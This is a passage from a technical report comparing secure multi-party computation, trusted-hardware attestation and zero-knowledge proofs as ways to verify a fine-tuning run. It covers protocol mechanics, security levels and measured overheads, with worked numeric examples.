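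With three parties, replicated sharing makes triples unnecessary. The hospital splits each number into three shares and gives every party two of them. To keep the numbers small, let 7 = 1 + 2 + 4 and 5 = 3 + 1 + 1. Party 1 holds the first and second shares of both numbers, party 2 the second and third, and party 3 the third and first. The product has nine terms, and for each term at least one party holds both factors:

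- Party 1 calculates 1×3 + 1×1 + 2×3 = 10.
- Party 2 calculates 2×1 + 2×1 + 4×1 = 8.
- Party 3 calculates 4×1 + 4×3 + 1×1 = 17.

The results add up to 35. Each party hides its result by adding a random number, then sends the masked result to one neighbour. The three random numbers are chosen to add up to zero. Every party then holds two shares of the product again. However, any two parties together hold all three shares, so they can read everything.

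Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* that most protocols for deep learning support at most four parties. Larger groups can use Shamir sharing, which hides a number as the value of a polynomial at zero. The line $7+3X$ hides 7 and gives three parties the shares 10, 13 and 16, while $5+2X$ hides 5 and gives them 7, 9 and 11. Any two shares of a number determine its line, but one share reveals nothing about the number. If each party multiplies its two shares, the results, 70, 117 and 176, lie on a curve of degree two whose value at zero is 35, the product of the hidden numbers. Finding that curve takes three points, one more than finding a line. This is why Shamir multiplication requires that fewer than half of the parties collude.

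### Why comparisons, truncation and activations take extra rounds

An activation such as ReLU depends on whether a number is negative, which neither share reveals. To find the sign, the parties convert their shares into binary digits and add them under protection to get the top digit. Because a carry from the lowest digit can affect the highest, they combine carries in pairs, then in fours and so on, which takes about six rounds for a 64-bit number. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-party protocol for fine-tuning in which one comparison of 64-bit numbers requires 432 bytes of communication per party. Comparisons are also difficult in a three-party protocol, especially over slow or distant connections, according to Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025).

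Smooth functions need long chains of multiplications. To calculate the exponentials in softmax, Xie and colleagues divide each score by 128, evaluate a polynomial, and square the result seven times. Each squaring uses the previous result, so the squarings alone take seven rounds. Finding the largest score in each row and dividing by the sum take more rounds.

Truncation, the division that removes the extra scale factor after a fixed-point multiplication, can go wrong when each server divides its own share. Suppose servers A and B hold 120 modulo 1,000 as the shares 950 and 170 and want to divide it by 10. Dividing each share gives 95 + 17 = 112 instead of 12, because the original shares add up to 1,120, which wraps past 1,000. B can correct for the wrap by using 1,000 − (1,000 − 170)/10 = 917 as its new share, since 95 + 917 is 12 modulo 1,000. But if the shares are 50 and 70, which don't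 wrap, the same rule gives 5 + 907 = 912. The rule fails in this way for about 12% of the possible ways to split 120 into two shares.

With 64-bit shares and 16 fractional bits, Xie and colleagues put the chance that truncating a product $x$ fails at about $|x|\cdot 2^{-31}$. A failure shifts the result by about $2^{32}$. Failures are rare for any one product, but a training step truncates millions. Exact truncation avoids these failures but requires extra communication for every product.

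### Communication for one layer

Take a layer that turns 4,096 tokens, with 4,096 numbers each, into 16,384 numbers per token. With replicated sharing, each party adds up all its terms for an output entry before sending anything, so it sends one number per entry however long the sum is. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HawkEye*, a tool that predicts communication costs, list 192 bits and one round for a 64-bit multiplication among three parties, or 8 bytes per party. For the whole layer, each party therefore sends

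$$4{,}096\times16{,}384\times8\ \text{bytes}\approx537\ \text{MB}$$

before truncation. At 3 gigabits per second this takes 1.4 seconds. An A100 at its rated peak would do the ordinary multiplication in about 2 milliseconds. The backward pass adds another 537 megabytes for the gradient of the weights and 134 for the gradient passed to the previous layer, which brings the total to 1.2 gigabytes per party. With Beaver triples, the forward product alone would take 671 megabytes, since the servers have to reveal a masked copy of both input matrices.

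If the layer ends in a ReLU, the activation needs far more data than the multiplication. Each of the output's 67 million entries requires a 432-byte comparison, which adds up to 29 gigabytes per party. Where a small error does no harm, Xie and colleagues compare shortened numbers, which takes 88 bytes per comparison for 16-bit numbers.

Engineers can calculate these totals before running anything. Ruan and colleagues explain that the sequence of operations in a secure program must not depend on the secret data, because the sequence would then reveal something about that data.

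Network delay adds to the time spent sending the bytes. Xie and colleagues count 1,208 rounds for the forward and backward passes of one training step that trains adapters in eight transformer blocks. Their slower test network has a round-trip delay of 40 milliseconds. A round takes at least half of that if both parties send at the same time, so waiting adds 24 to 48 seconds per step. On their fast local network, waiting adds at most one second.

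The number of rounds grows with the depth of the network but hardly with the width of its layers, because the parties can process all the numbers in a layer together. At the same rate per block, each step of training all of an 80-block model would take about 12,000 rounds, which means 4 to 8 minutes of waiting. More bandwidth or faster GPUs would not shorten this wait.

### From semi-honest parties to guaranteed output

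The calculations so far assume that each party sends the numbers the protocol requires. Protocols differ in what happens when a party doesn't.

- Semi-honest security promises nothing about the result if somebody deviates.
- With malicious security with abort, the honest parties either obtain the correct result or stop. A cheater can still halt the run, and the others may not know who did it.
- Identifiable abort adds that the honest parties agree on at least one cheater, whom they can exclude or fine.
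- Guaranteed output means that the honest parties get the correct result whatever the cheaters do.

Security with abort may often be enough for a long training run, because the parties can keep shares of a checkpoint and restart from it. But if they can't identify the cheater, the same party can stop the run again.

An honest majority makes the higher levels much easier to reach. With replicated sharing among three parties, two of them hold each share, so if one party lies, its claim can conflict with what an honest party knows. In a dishonest-majority setting, which includes every two-party protocol, a party may have to protect itself even if all the others collude. For most calculations, the parties in this setting cannot guarantee output, because one of them learns the result first and can leave before sending what the others need to learn it.

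A partly trusted helper can overcome this limit. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (2025) adds a semi-honest helper to a group of $n$ servers, and the protocol then delivers a result even if up to $n-2$ servers are malicious. The helper identifies the cheaters and reveals their shares to the other servers. If $n-1$ servers cheat, the protocol stops, because revealing their shares would give the last server every share and thus the secret input. The tests covered inference with a small network, which is much easier than training.

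*Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) shows that a party that deviates from a semi-honest protocol can corrupt the trained model without being detected.

### Authentication codes on shares

With a dishonest majority, the standard defence is to attach a secret tag to every shared number. The servers share a random key $\alpha$ that neither knows, and for each value $x$ they also share the tag $\alpha x$. In the field of 101 elements, let $\alpha=17$, split into 9 for A and 8 for B. The value 7, still split into 62 and 46, has the tag $17 \times 7 = 119$, which is 18 modulo 101. The servers hold this tag as 70 and 49.

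Suppose B adds 3 to its share when the servers reveal the value, so that A sees 10 instead of 7. Each server multiplies its share of the key by the revealed value and subtracts its share of the tag. A gets 9×10 − 70 = 20, and B gets 8×10 − 49 = 31. These results should sum to zero, but they sum to 51, so A stops the run. With the true value, the results would have been −7 and 7. The servers commit to their results before showing them, so B cannot see A's result and then choose one that cancels it.

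To escape detection, B would have had to adjust its result by exactly $3\alpha$. It doesn't know $\alpha$, so its chance of guessing it is 1 in 101, and would be negligible in a large field. Tags stay valid under addition because the sum of two tags is the tag of the sum. They also stay valid under multiplication if the numbers in the Beaver triples carry tags.

The tags double the storage and at least double most of the local arithmetic. They add little communication per revealed number if the servers check thousands of numbers at once with a random combination. Without a trusted dealer, the servers must first make triples with valid tags and prove to each other that the triples are correct, which usually adds more overhead than the tags themselves.

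Systems for deep learning also tend to calculate modulo $2^{64}$, where simple tags are weak. If a cheater adds $2^{63}$ to a value, the correct tag changes by zero if the key is even and by $2^{63}$ if it is odd, so the cheater can guess the new tag half the time. Using longer numbers, such as 128 bits instead of 64, fixes this but doubles the size of many messages.

Protocols with an honest majority can avoid tags by comparing duplicate shares and testing products. In favourable cases, they take less than twice as long as semi-honest protocols. Some four-party protocols that tolerate one malicious party run about as fast as three-party semi-honest protocols.

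### What parties have trained

Early systems mostly trained small image classifiers from scratch. SecureNN (2019) used three parties to train classifiers of handwritten digits, and Falcon (2021) added a mode that is secure against one malicious party in three. CryptGPU and Piranha moved the arithmetic on secret shares to graphics cards, and in 2022 Piranha trained a VGG image network in a little over a day. Keller and Sun's quantized training (2022) took 3.5 hours to bring a four-layer digit classifier to 99.2% accuracy, within 0.2 percentage points of the same network trained normally. *MPC-enabled Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Training against Malicious Attack* (Liu, Tjuawinata and colleagues, 2020) describes training protocols that work for any number of parties and protect the honest ones against fraudulent messages.

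Newer work on language models again assumes semi-honest parties. In *SecP-Tuning*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the time and communication needed to fine-tune all of RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer language model from 2019, on secret-shared values. One step with texts of 512 tokens sent 971 gigabytes over a local network. The paper gives a total time of 652 seconds, but the three stages it lists add up to 792 seconds. The higher figure is probably right, since it fits the paper's statement that the backward pass and the optimizer take 73% of the time.

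SecP-Tuning avoids the backward pass. It trains only a short prompt, which the data owner improves by trial and error after seeing the model's outputs. Xie and colleagues show that revealing such outputs can let the data owner copy the provider's trained adapter. In their experiments on a simple sentiment test, a data owner who followed the rules could use the outputs of earlier protocols to build a copy that agreed with the original on at least about 94% of test sentences.

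Their system, VeilTune, keeps everything in shares until the end, including the gradients and the optimizer's averages. It trains LoRA adapters of rank 4 in the last eight blocks of RoBERTa-large. The data owner can run the earlier blocks alone because the base model is public. The table compares complete runs on the sentiment test, all with two semi-honest parties.

| Method | Network | Time | Communication |
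|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, measured by Luo and colleagues | 3 Gbps, 0.8 ms | 65.9 hours | 67.4 TB |
| SecP-Tuning, measured by Luo and colleagues | 3 Gbps, 0.8 ms | 8.8 hours | 14.2 TB |
| VeilTune, measured by Xie and colleagues | 3 Gbps, 0.8 ms | 2.5 hours | 3.9 TB per party |
| VeilTune, measured by Xie and colleagues | 200 Mbps, 40 ms | 27.7 hours | 3.9 TB per party |

VeilTune's run had 150 steps on a training set of 32 sentences, averaging 17 tokens. Each step took 59.6 seconds on the fast network and required 25.9 gigabytes of communication, or about 48 megabytes per token. That figure probably counts both data sent and data received, because a 3-gigabit link would need 69 seconds to carry it in one direction. Based on the operation count, an A100 would run the same step without protection in a few hundredths of a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the overhead factor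 is probably a thousand or more. The times exclude the work a trusted dealer does to prepare the triples, which adds about a quarter to the communication.

Xie and colleagues call VeilTune the first protocol to fine-tune a pretrained language model with backpropagation entirely under multi-party computation. That claim seems too broad. *PriFFT* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) had already described fine-tuning on values shared between a client and a server, at 2.23 times the speed of an earlier secret-sharing method, and Luo and colleagues had timed full fine-tuning as a baseline.

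Bandwidth also limits how fast small models train. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026) reports a three-party run that trained a small network for 20 passes over its data. The run took about 1,200 seconds at 5 gigabits per second and 2,700 seconds at 1 gigabit per second, with the same network delay.

VeilTune's accuracy was 0.3 to 1.7 points below that of ordinary training on four tasks, but the way it achieves this complicates any claim about the run. To avoid the overhead of exact truncation, it discards any step whose gradient is implausibly large. It discarded about 10% of the steps on the sentiment test and half on the task with the longest texts, and neither party learns which steps were discarded. Without this rule, accuracy on one task fell from 65.7% to 52.7%, close to guessing.

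The declared update rule $U$ would therefore have to include the discarding. Even then, two honest runs of the secure computation in integers, with the same data, order and training seed, can skip different steps and end with different weights, because the failures depend on the random shares.

### What an outsider can check

In a protocol with malicious security, a participant that knows it followed the protocol can trust that the result is correct for the inputs the parties supplied, provided its assumptions about the other parties hold. The inputs may still be false, as with a zero-knowledge proof. VeilTune, SecP-Tuning and PriFFT assume semi-honest parties, so they provide no evidence of training integrity, even to the participants.

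A regulator who arrives after the run can't rely on the tag checks, because parties who pool their secrets learn the key $\alpha$ and could have made up the record. The hidden checks on encrypted training have the same weakness.

Publicly auditable multi-party computation, which Baum, Damgård and Orlandi proposed in 2014, closes this gap with commitments. The parties post commitments to their inputs and to the Beaver triples on a public board, followed by every value they reveal. With Pedersen commitments, anyone can multiply a commitment to $x$ by a commitment to $y$ to get a commitment to $x+y$, so an auditor can repeat all the additions without seeing the numbers. The auditor can also repeat the multiplications, because once $d$ and $e$ are public, the formula $c+db+ea+de$ contains only additions and multiplications by known numbers. Finally, the auditor checks that the announced result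 opens the commitment it calculated.

The auditor also needs proof that the triples are correct. With that proof, it will catch a wrong result even if every participant was corrupt, although confidentiality still requires at least one honest participant. But checking the matrix product in the layer above would take the auditor about 550 billion multiplications on commitments, each far slower than an ordinary multiplication, unless it checked random combinations of rows instead.

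The parties can spare the auditor this work by jointly producing a zero-knowledge proof. After training, they hold the witness (the full tables of weights, gradients and intermediate values) in shares, and they run the proving program as a multi-party computation. Commitments are easy to divide, because each party commits to its own share of a table and multiplying these commitments gives a commitment to the whole table. The sumcheck and lookups require the parties to exchange messages, because they involve multiplying shared values. The finished proof looks like one from a single trainer, and the auditor checks it in the same way.

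Ozdemir and Boneh called this a collaborative proof in 2022. They found that several parties on a 3-gigabit connection could produce one in about the time a single prover needs if a majority of them were honest, and in about twice that time if all but one might be malicious. Those figures cover only the proving. To prove training, the parties would have to do both the secure computation and the work of an ordinary proof, each of which can multiply the work by about a thousand. The proof's equations would also have to describe the arithmetic the parties used. If the equations require exact rounding, the proof would fail on values that are off by one because of local truncation.

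### When one owner runs every server

Secret sharing protects data only while the holders keep their shares apart. Sander and Eisenbarth (*SILENZIO*, 2025) point out that this separation is hard to guarantee when the servers belong to the same organization or fall under the same jurisdiction. A court or an intelligence service could demand all the shares at once.

If one company owns all three servers, it can read everything and make any server send anything. The arrangement may still help against a hacker or a dishonest employee who controls only one machine. But it gives a customer or regulator no more reason to believe the company's claim than ordinary training would, whatever the protocol's formal level of security. A dealer the company controls creates the same problem, because a party that knows the numbers in a Beaver triple can work out $x$ and $y$ from the revealed $d$ and $e$.

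A verifier can solve this by running one of the servers. In a two-party protocol with malicious security and no outside dealer, it would need to trust only its own machine. With three parties and an honest majority, it would also need a second server that is independent of the trainer. In either case, the verifier has to take part in every step of training, with fast enough hardware and a fast enough network connection. Even VeilTune's 32 sentences would require 3.9 terabytes of communication, without the overhead of malicious security.

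## What does trusted hardware attest about a training run?

A verifier who doesn't want to run a server in a multi-party computation can instead trust the company that made the trainer's processors. The verifier's evidence is remote attestation, in which the processor signs a statement of which program it loaded. The trainer can keep using ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and rounding differences between chips don't matter because nobody has to repeat the run.

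Trusted hardware added 11 to 24% to the time for a training step on eight current GPUs, whereas a zero-knowledge proof multiplies the work by about a thousand. The standard attestation doesn't include the training data or the final weights, so the training program has to add them. The verifier also has to trust the chip maker and everyone with physical access to the machines.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

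Suppose the education start-up wants evidence that its provider ran an agreed fine-tuning program. The evidence depends on a chain of steps.

1. At the factory, the maker puts a secret key into each chip and certifies the matching public key. In NVIDIA's H100, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describe it, the key sits in fuses that only one internal security processor can read.
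2. When the provider launches the program, the processor computes a hash of the code and its configuration. Engineers call this hash the measurement.
3. The processor isolates the program and encrypts its memory with a key that the provider's own operating system never sees. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine in this way. Intel's older SGX protects a smaller area called an enclave.
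4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and a random number, the nonce, that the start-up has just chosen. The nonce stops the provider from reusing an old report, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains.
5. The start-up checks the signature against the maker's certificates, checks the nonce, and compares the measurement with the value it expects.

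*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of signing in Intel's TDX. The processor first attaches an authentication code that only the same machine can check. A small enclave supplied by Intel then checks the code and adds a signature that outsiders can verify.

The start-up also has to know which measurement to expect. It can build the program from source code and compute the hash itself, or accept the value from someone it trusts. Either way, the measurement is only useful if someone has read the code, because a program with a backdoor has a valid measurement too.

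### Extending the protection to GPUs

NVIDIA added a confidential-computing mode to its GPUs with the H100. A GPU in this mode works only with a protected virtual machine on the main processor. When the GPU starts, its security processor checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before running it. The GPU and the virtual machine then agree on a shared secret, from which they derive encryption keys, and the GPU signs an attestation report. The verifier needs reports from both the GPU and the main processor, because otherwise the provider could attach an ordinary GPU and tamper with its calculations.

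The provider could tap the connection between the two chips, so the sender encrypts all data and adds tags that reveal any change. The data stay in a staging buffer in ordinary memory until the receiver copies and decrypts them.

Protection between GPUs depends on the GPU generation. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor NVLink, the fast link between GPUs, so secure traffic must pass through the main processor. The next generation, Blackwell, adds both kinds of encryption. NVIDIA also offers an H100 mode that leaves NVLink unencrypted, on the assumption that the link is safe. Lee, Wang and colleagues note in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) that this mode works only with a fixed set of eight GPUs. It may satisfy a verifier worried about hostile software, but not one worried about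 someone tapping the wires.

Large training runs also need connections between machines. Network cards normally read GPU memory directly, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that confidential mode blocks this. Data sent between GPUs on different machines must instead pass through both machines' main processors. A new standard for attaching devices could remove this detour, but the machine that Asad and Grunseid tested doesn't support it yet.

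Outsiders can check little of this system because NVIDIA keeps most of the components closed. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct how it works from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages. They couldn't establish which internal processor prepares the GPU's report, since an NVIDIA talk and the company's patents identify different ones. They think this doesn't affect security, because both processors are inside the trusted boundary, but a verifier still has to trust NVIDIA's account of much of the design.

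### Why a valid report does not identify the run

The processor takes the measurement at launch, before the program has read any data. If the provider launches the approved program once with the start-up's textbooks and once with some poisoned documents added, the two launch reports contain the same information about the program, apart from the nonce. The report would also be the same if the provider stopped the program after a minute instead of finishing the training.

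To support a trajectory claim, the program has to record details of its run in a short field of the report. It hashes the data and settings as it reads them, hashes the weights when training ends, and has the processor sign a report with these hashes in the field. The verifier knows from the measurement which code ran, and that this code writes the hashes only after training on those inputs.

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) is an early system of this kind, now mainly of historical interest. It runs an ordinary training script, written in the common neural network library PyTorch, in an SGX enclave, and its report ties the finished model to the dataset, the architecture and the settings. The provider controls the disk that holds the data, so if a program hashed a file and then reopened it for training, the provider could swap in a different file in between. Laminator prevents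 this by hashing each file as it reads it into protected memory.

Other Laminator enclaves measure a model's accuracy or the make-up of a dataset, such as the proportion of women in it. A verifier can link reports that contain the same hash. For example, one report could show that a model was trained on a certain dataset, and another that half the people in that dataset were women. But Laminator ran only on the CPU, and the largest model tested had 14.7 million parameters.

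PAL\*M extends the method to language models and GPUs. The datasets for these models may not fit in protected memory, and training programs usually fetch records from disk in random order. An ordinary hash of the records in the order the program reads them would differ between runs, so the verifier would have no fixed value to compare it with.

Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record separately, together with its position number, and multiply the hashes modulo a large prime. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the result. For example, if the prime is 101 and three records have the hashes 7, 20 and 33, then 7 × 20 = 140, which reduces to 39, and 39 × 33 = 1,287, which reduces to 75. Starting with 33 × 7 = 231, which reduces to 29, and then multiplying by 20 also gives 75. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime, so a trainer can't feasibly find other records with the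 same product. Including the position number makes it possible to detect a provider that returns record 5 when the program asked for record 8.

The product is the same whatever order the model saw the data in, so the verifier has to infer the order from the approved code and settings. This works only if the code and settings fix the random seed.

For fine-tuning, the signed report covers hashes of the starting model ($\theta_0$), the dataset ($D$), the settings ($h_t$), the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the resulting model ($\theta_T$), along with the GPU's report. The measurement of the code corresponds to $U$ in the trajectory claim. The report does not include a hash of the optimizer's running averages. This omission is harmless in an uninterrupted run, because the averages stay in protected memory. But long runs often stop and resume from a checkpoint on disk, and a provider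 could alter the averages in between. To rule this out, the reports before and after the break would have to contain a hash of the same full state, as in a chain of step proofs.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked their protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches for ways to forge or replay messages. The check confirmed that the protocol meets their security goals if the chips protect their keys.

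### How much time the hashing adds

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested PAL\*M on one H100 with 94 gigabytes of memory, attached to an Intel server with TDX. They trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in its 124-million-parameter version on a collection of books, which took about 6.7 hours. With the dataset in protected memory, hashing and attestation added about three seconds. With the dataset on disk, the run took 425 minutes instead of 401, an overhead factor of 1.059. (The published figure of 5.61% is the extra time as a share of the longer run.)

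For LoRA fine-tuning of three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, the reported overhead was at most 2.27%. Hashing takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record regardless of model size, so it takes up a smaller share of the time when each record takes longer to train on. Producing the signed reports took one or two seconds per run.

These figures leave out the overhead of the protected environment, because the baseline was the same TDX machine without the hashing. They also apply to a single GPU, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave attestation of distributed training to future work. The start-up's 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, which wouldn't fit on the GPU used for these measurements.

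### How much confidential mode slows training

Confidential mode hardly slows calculations inside a GPU. The slowdown comes from encrypted transfers and from the commands the CPU sends to start each piece of GPU work. Asad and Grunseid, of the vendor Confidential.ai, measured 15.7 microseconds per command with confidential mode on and 3.45 with it off.

The overhead is probably small for training on a single GPU. The main processor can queue commands in advance, so the GPU doesn't wait if each command takes longer to run than the 16 microseconds needed to send the next one. A step with 5,000 commands would lose about 61 milliseconds even if none of the delay overlapped with calculation. Lee and colleagues trained models on one H100 in confidential mode, but only to validate their simulation of larger systems, and they don't report the overhead factor.

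When training uses several GPUs, the exchanges between them matter more. In data-parallel training, each GPU holds a copy of the model, processes its own part of the batch, and adds its gradients to those of the others. The GPUs usually do this in a ring. Each one passes part of its gradients to its neighbour, which adds its own and passes the sum on. The GPUs then pass the completed sums round the ring again so that every GPU has all of them.

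With $n$ GPUs, this takes $2(n-1)$ rounds, and in every round each GPU encrypts one message and decrypts another. Training software also splits the gradients into $k$ portions, so that it can send the first ones while the GPU is still calculating the rest. The number of encryptions and decryptions per GPU in one training step is then

$$4k(n-1)$$

For the image classifier ResNet-50 on four GPUs, $k$ is 5 and the total is 60. For GPT-2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, $k$ is 142 and the total is 1,704. Splitting the gradients saves time without encryption, but encryption adds a fixed delay to each small message, and these delays soon outweigh the saving.

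| Measurement | GPUs | Model | Overhead factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s, built-in encryption | 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 1.13 |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s, built-in encryption | The same model, 8-bit numbers | 1.24 |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s, built-in encryption | Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 1.11 |
| Lee and colleagues | 4 GPUs, simulated encryption | Average over the models tested | 8.68 |
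| Lee and colleagues | 4 GPUs, simulated encryption | GPT-2-XL | 41.6, or 3.03 with larger messages |
| Lee and colleagues | 8 GPUs, simulated encryption | GPT-2-XL | 81.8 |

The B200 results are the better guide to current hardware. NVIDIA hadn't released a driver for this kind of multi-GPU training when Lee and colleagues did their tests, so they wrote their own encryption routines, which ran on the GPUs alongside the training. Each GPU also processed only one text per step in the GPT-2 tests, which left very little calculation between exchanges, so a larger batch would have lowered the factor.

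Their results still show how much message size matters. For GPT-2-XL, combining the gradients into 9 large transfers instead of 145 smaller ones cut the total encryption overhead by about 90%, because each large transfer took only 1.6 times as long to encrypt as a smaller one.

Asad and Grunseid ran each job twice on one machine, with and without protection. A training step for the 41-billion-parameter model in 16-bit precision took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 seconds without it. They attribute the slowdown in all three jobs entirely to encrypted exchanges between GPUs. The third job trained a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token and has to send the token to the GPUs that hold them.

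The 1.24-fold slowdown with 8-bit numbers needs another explanation. The unprotected step was slightly longer with 8-bit numbers, at 14.5 seconds, which contradicts Asad and Grunseid's suggestion that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the step, so that exchanges take up more of it. Lost bandwidth can't explain the slowdown either, because encryption reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by at most 18% in their tests, and even a step made up entirely of transfers would then take only about 22% longer. The delay for small messages, which rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds, probably contributes, and the slower commands may too. Their summary puts the training overhead at 10 to 13%, which leaves out the 8-bit run.

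Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of running a finished model in confidential mode. It was 1 to 3% in well-configured setups and 30 to 40% with standard software that they hadn't adapted to that mode. Neither range applies to training, which exchanges much more data between GPUs.

None of these tests covered training across several machines in confidential mode, but the reported transfer speed allows a rough estimate of the slowdown. If eight GPUs share a 41-billion-parameter model, each holds about 10 gigabytes of 16-bit gradients. To combine these with the gradients from other machines, each GPU sends up to about 20 gigabytes and receives as much. The encrypted path to the main processor carries about 10 gigabytes per second, so the exchange would take 2 to 4 seconds, depending on whether data can move in both directions at once. If none of this overlapped with computation, it would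 add 15 to 30% to a 14-second training step, not counting network delays.

If the figures for confidential mode and PAL\*M's hashing both applied to the same job, the combined factor would be about 1.13 × 1.06, or 1.2. For older GPUs without a confidential mode, the protected processor in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* rechecks a random sample of the GPU's work.

### What the verifier has to trust

An attestation is a digital signature, so anyone with the hardware maker's certificates and the expected measurements can check it. It doesn't reveal the data or the weights, although if it includes a plain hash of the dataset, anyone who already has a copy can confirm that the trainer used it. Relying on the signature requires much broader assumptions than relying on a zero-knowledge proof.

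The verifier must trust the chip's maker to keep its signing keys secret and to certify only genuine chips. A government that could compel the maker to certify a false key could obtain valid reports for training that never happened. PAL\*M's prototype also relies on a service run by NVIDIA to check the GPU's report. The verifier must also trust the supply chain, because there is no practical way to inspect a finished chip for changes made during design or manufacture.

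Firmware is another weak point. Gu and colleagues cite about a dozen publications on security flaws in Intel's and AMD's protected virtual machines. Intel and AMD can fix many of these flaws with updates, so a verifier should reject reports from machines with outdated firmware. A flaw in the main processor also endangers the GPU, because whoever controls the virtual machine controls what the GPU does.

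Side-channel attacks can defeat isolation without changing the program. Software outside the protected area infers secrets from traces such as timing or memory use. Inferring a patient record breaks confidentiality but doesn't affect training integrity, whereas an attacker who infers the key that signs reports can forge evidence for any run. Su and colleagues call hardware attestation "an important but incomplete trust boundary", partly because of such attacks on AI workloads. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave side channels to other defences.

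### When the trainer owns the machines

In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers defeated attestation on current Intel and AMD platforms. Both companies replied that their products are not meant to resist such physical attacks.

Research papers differ on which attacks they consider. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker may tap the connection to the GPU, replace its firmware or remove it from the machine, but they exclude opening the chip's package to probe the inside. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude all physical attacks, including tapping the memory connections and swapping GPUs. A verifier may therefore learn little about what the machine's owner could do from a claim that a system is secure "under the standard threat model".

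Excluding physical attacks from the threat model is easier to justify when the trainer rents its machines. If the start-up's provider uses a large cloud company's data centre, the provider has no physical access to the machines, and the cloud company has little reason to help it cheat. But when a developer trains in its own data centre, the party whose claim the verifier doubts has physical access to the machines, as much time as it needs and nobody watching.

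A developer who extracted a key from one chip could sign false reports that appear to come from that chip. The verifier can make this harder by recording which chips are in the cluster and requiring a report from each, so that a false claim about a thousand GPUs would take keys from many chips. But the developer would need to extract those keys only once and could then reuse them for every later claim.

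One reply is to make physical access detectable. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware for checking AI agreements should be tamper-evident, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use, because no device can be made completely tamper-proof against a state. One design he reviews puts a monitoring processor in a sealed enclosure, where it observes all data entering and leaving the AI chip. He says this design still needs research and has no working prototype. Somebody must also inspect the seals, which is less convenient than checking a signature remotely.

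Third-party custody needs no new chips. The trainer could run the job in a data centre that an independent company operates, or let that company control access to a locked part of the trainer's own building. The verifier then has to trust the company, and the arrangement fails if the trainer owns the company or can put pressure on it. It is also harder to arrange if the trainer has already built its own data centres and regards their layout as a trade secret.

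The maker can also revoke a key by adding its certificate to a public list, after which verifiers reject new reports signed with it. This only helps once somebody discovers the theft, and a developer that extracted a key from its own machine would have no reason to disclose the theft. Old reports signed with the key also become doubtful, since a thief can put any date on a forgery. If the trainer publishes a hash of each report in a public log as soon as the processor signs it, the verifier can still accept reports logged before the theft, as long as somebody can establish when it happened.

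## How do the four compare when given the same job?

VeriLoRA, which uses zero-knowledge proofs, is about 60 times as fast as VeilTune, which uses multi-party computation, when speed is measured as parameters times tokens per second. A training step in VeriLoRA takes 253 seconds and covers a 7-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens. A step in VeilTune takes 59.6 seconds, but it trains adapters in eight blocks of a small model on about 540 tokens.

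### Why the published figures don't form a ranking

Xia and colleagues warn that the performance figures in their overview of proof systems are not comparable, because the tests used different hardware, security levels, finite fields, number formats and text lengths. Batch size also varies, as Liao and colleagues timed VeriLoRA on one text per step, while VeilTune processes 32 sentences per step.

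Even the same program can give very different times in different tests. Xia and colleagues ran a reworked public version of zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model, and their timing for one layer implies about 25.5 minutes for all 32. That is 1.9 times as long as zkLLM's developers reported for a 13-billion-parameter model. The two tests used different software versions and different variants of the A100 card. When Xia and colleagues repeated a DeepProve test with matching settings, their result was within 11% of the published speed.

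The systems also provide different kinds of evidence. zkLLMPoT takes 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, but it proves only a test score and none of the training. VeilTune's time is for two parties who both follow the protocol, while VeriLoRA's proof is meant to expose a trainer who doesn't.

### One fine-tuning job, four estimates

Suppose an outside client orders 10,000 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model, with one text of 2,048 tokens per step. The model has the dimensions of LLaMA-2 7B, with 32 blocks and 4,096 numbers representing each token. Without verification, a step needs about 57 trillion operations, half of them to carry gradients back through the frozen weights. An A100 at half its rated speed would finish a step in about 0.37 seconds and the whole job in about an hour. That hour is the baseline for the overhead factors below.

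**Zero-knowledge proofs.** Liao and colleagues report 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, which comes to 14 to 29 days on one GPU. Xia and colleagues measured 253 seconds for this model and text length, which comes to 29 days. Their figure includes commitments to the values that change at each step and excludes only the one-off commitment to the frozen weights. Liao and colleagues time all commitments separately, at 232 seconds for this model, so a trainer who repeated all of them at every step would need up to 27 more days.

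The trainer can prove steps in parallel once it has run the training and saved the adapter after each step. With rank-8 adapters on one matrix per block, the saved copies would take up about 84 gigabytes. A hundred GPUs could then finish the proof in about seven hours, but the total compute would still be around 700 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the proof would cost $1,400 and the training $2.

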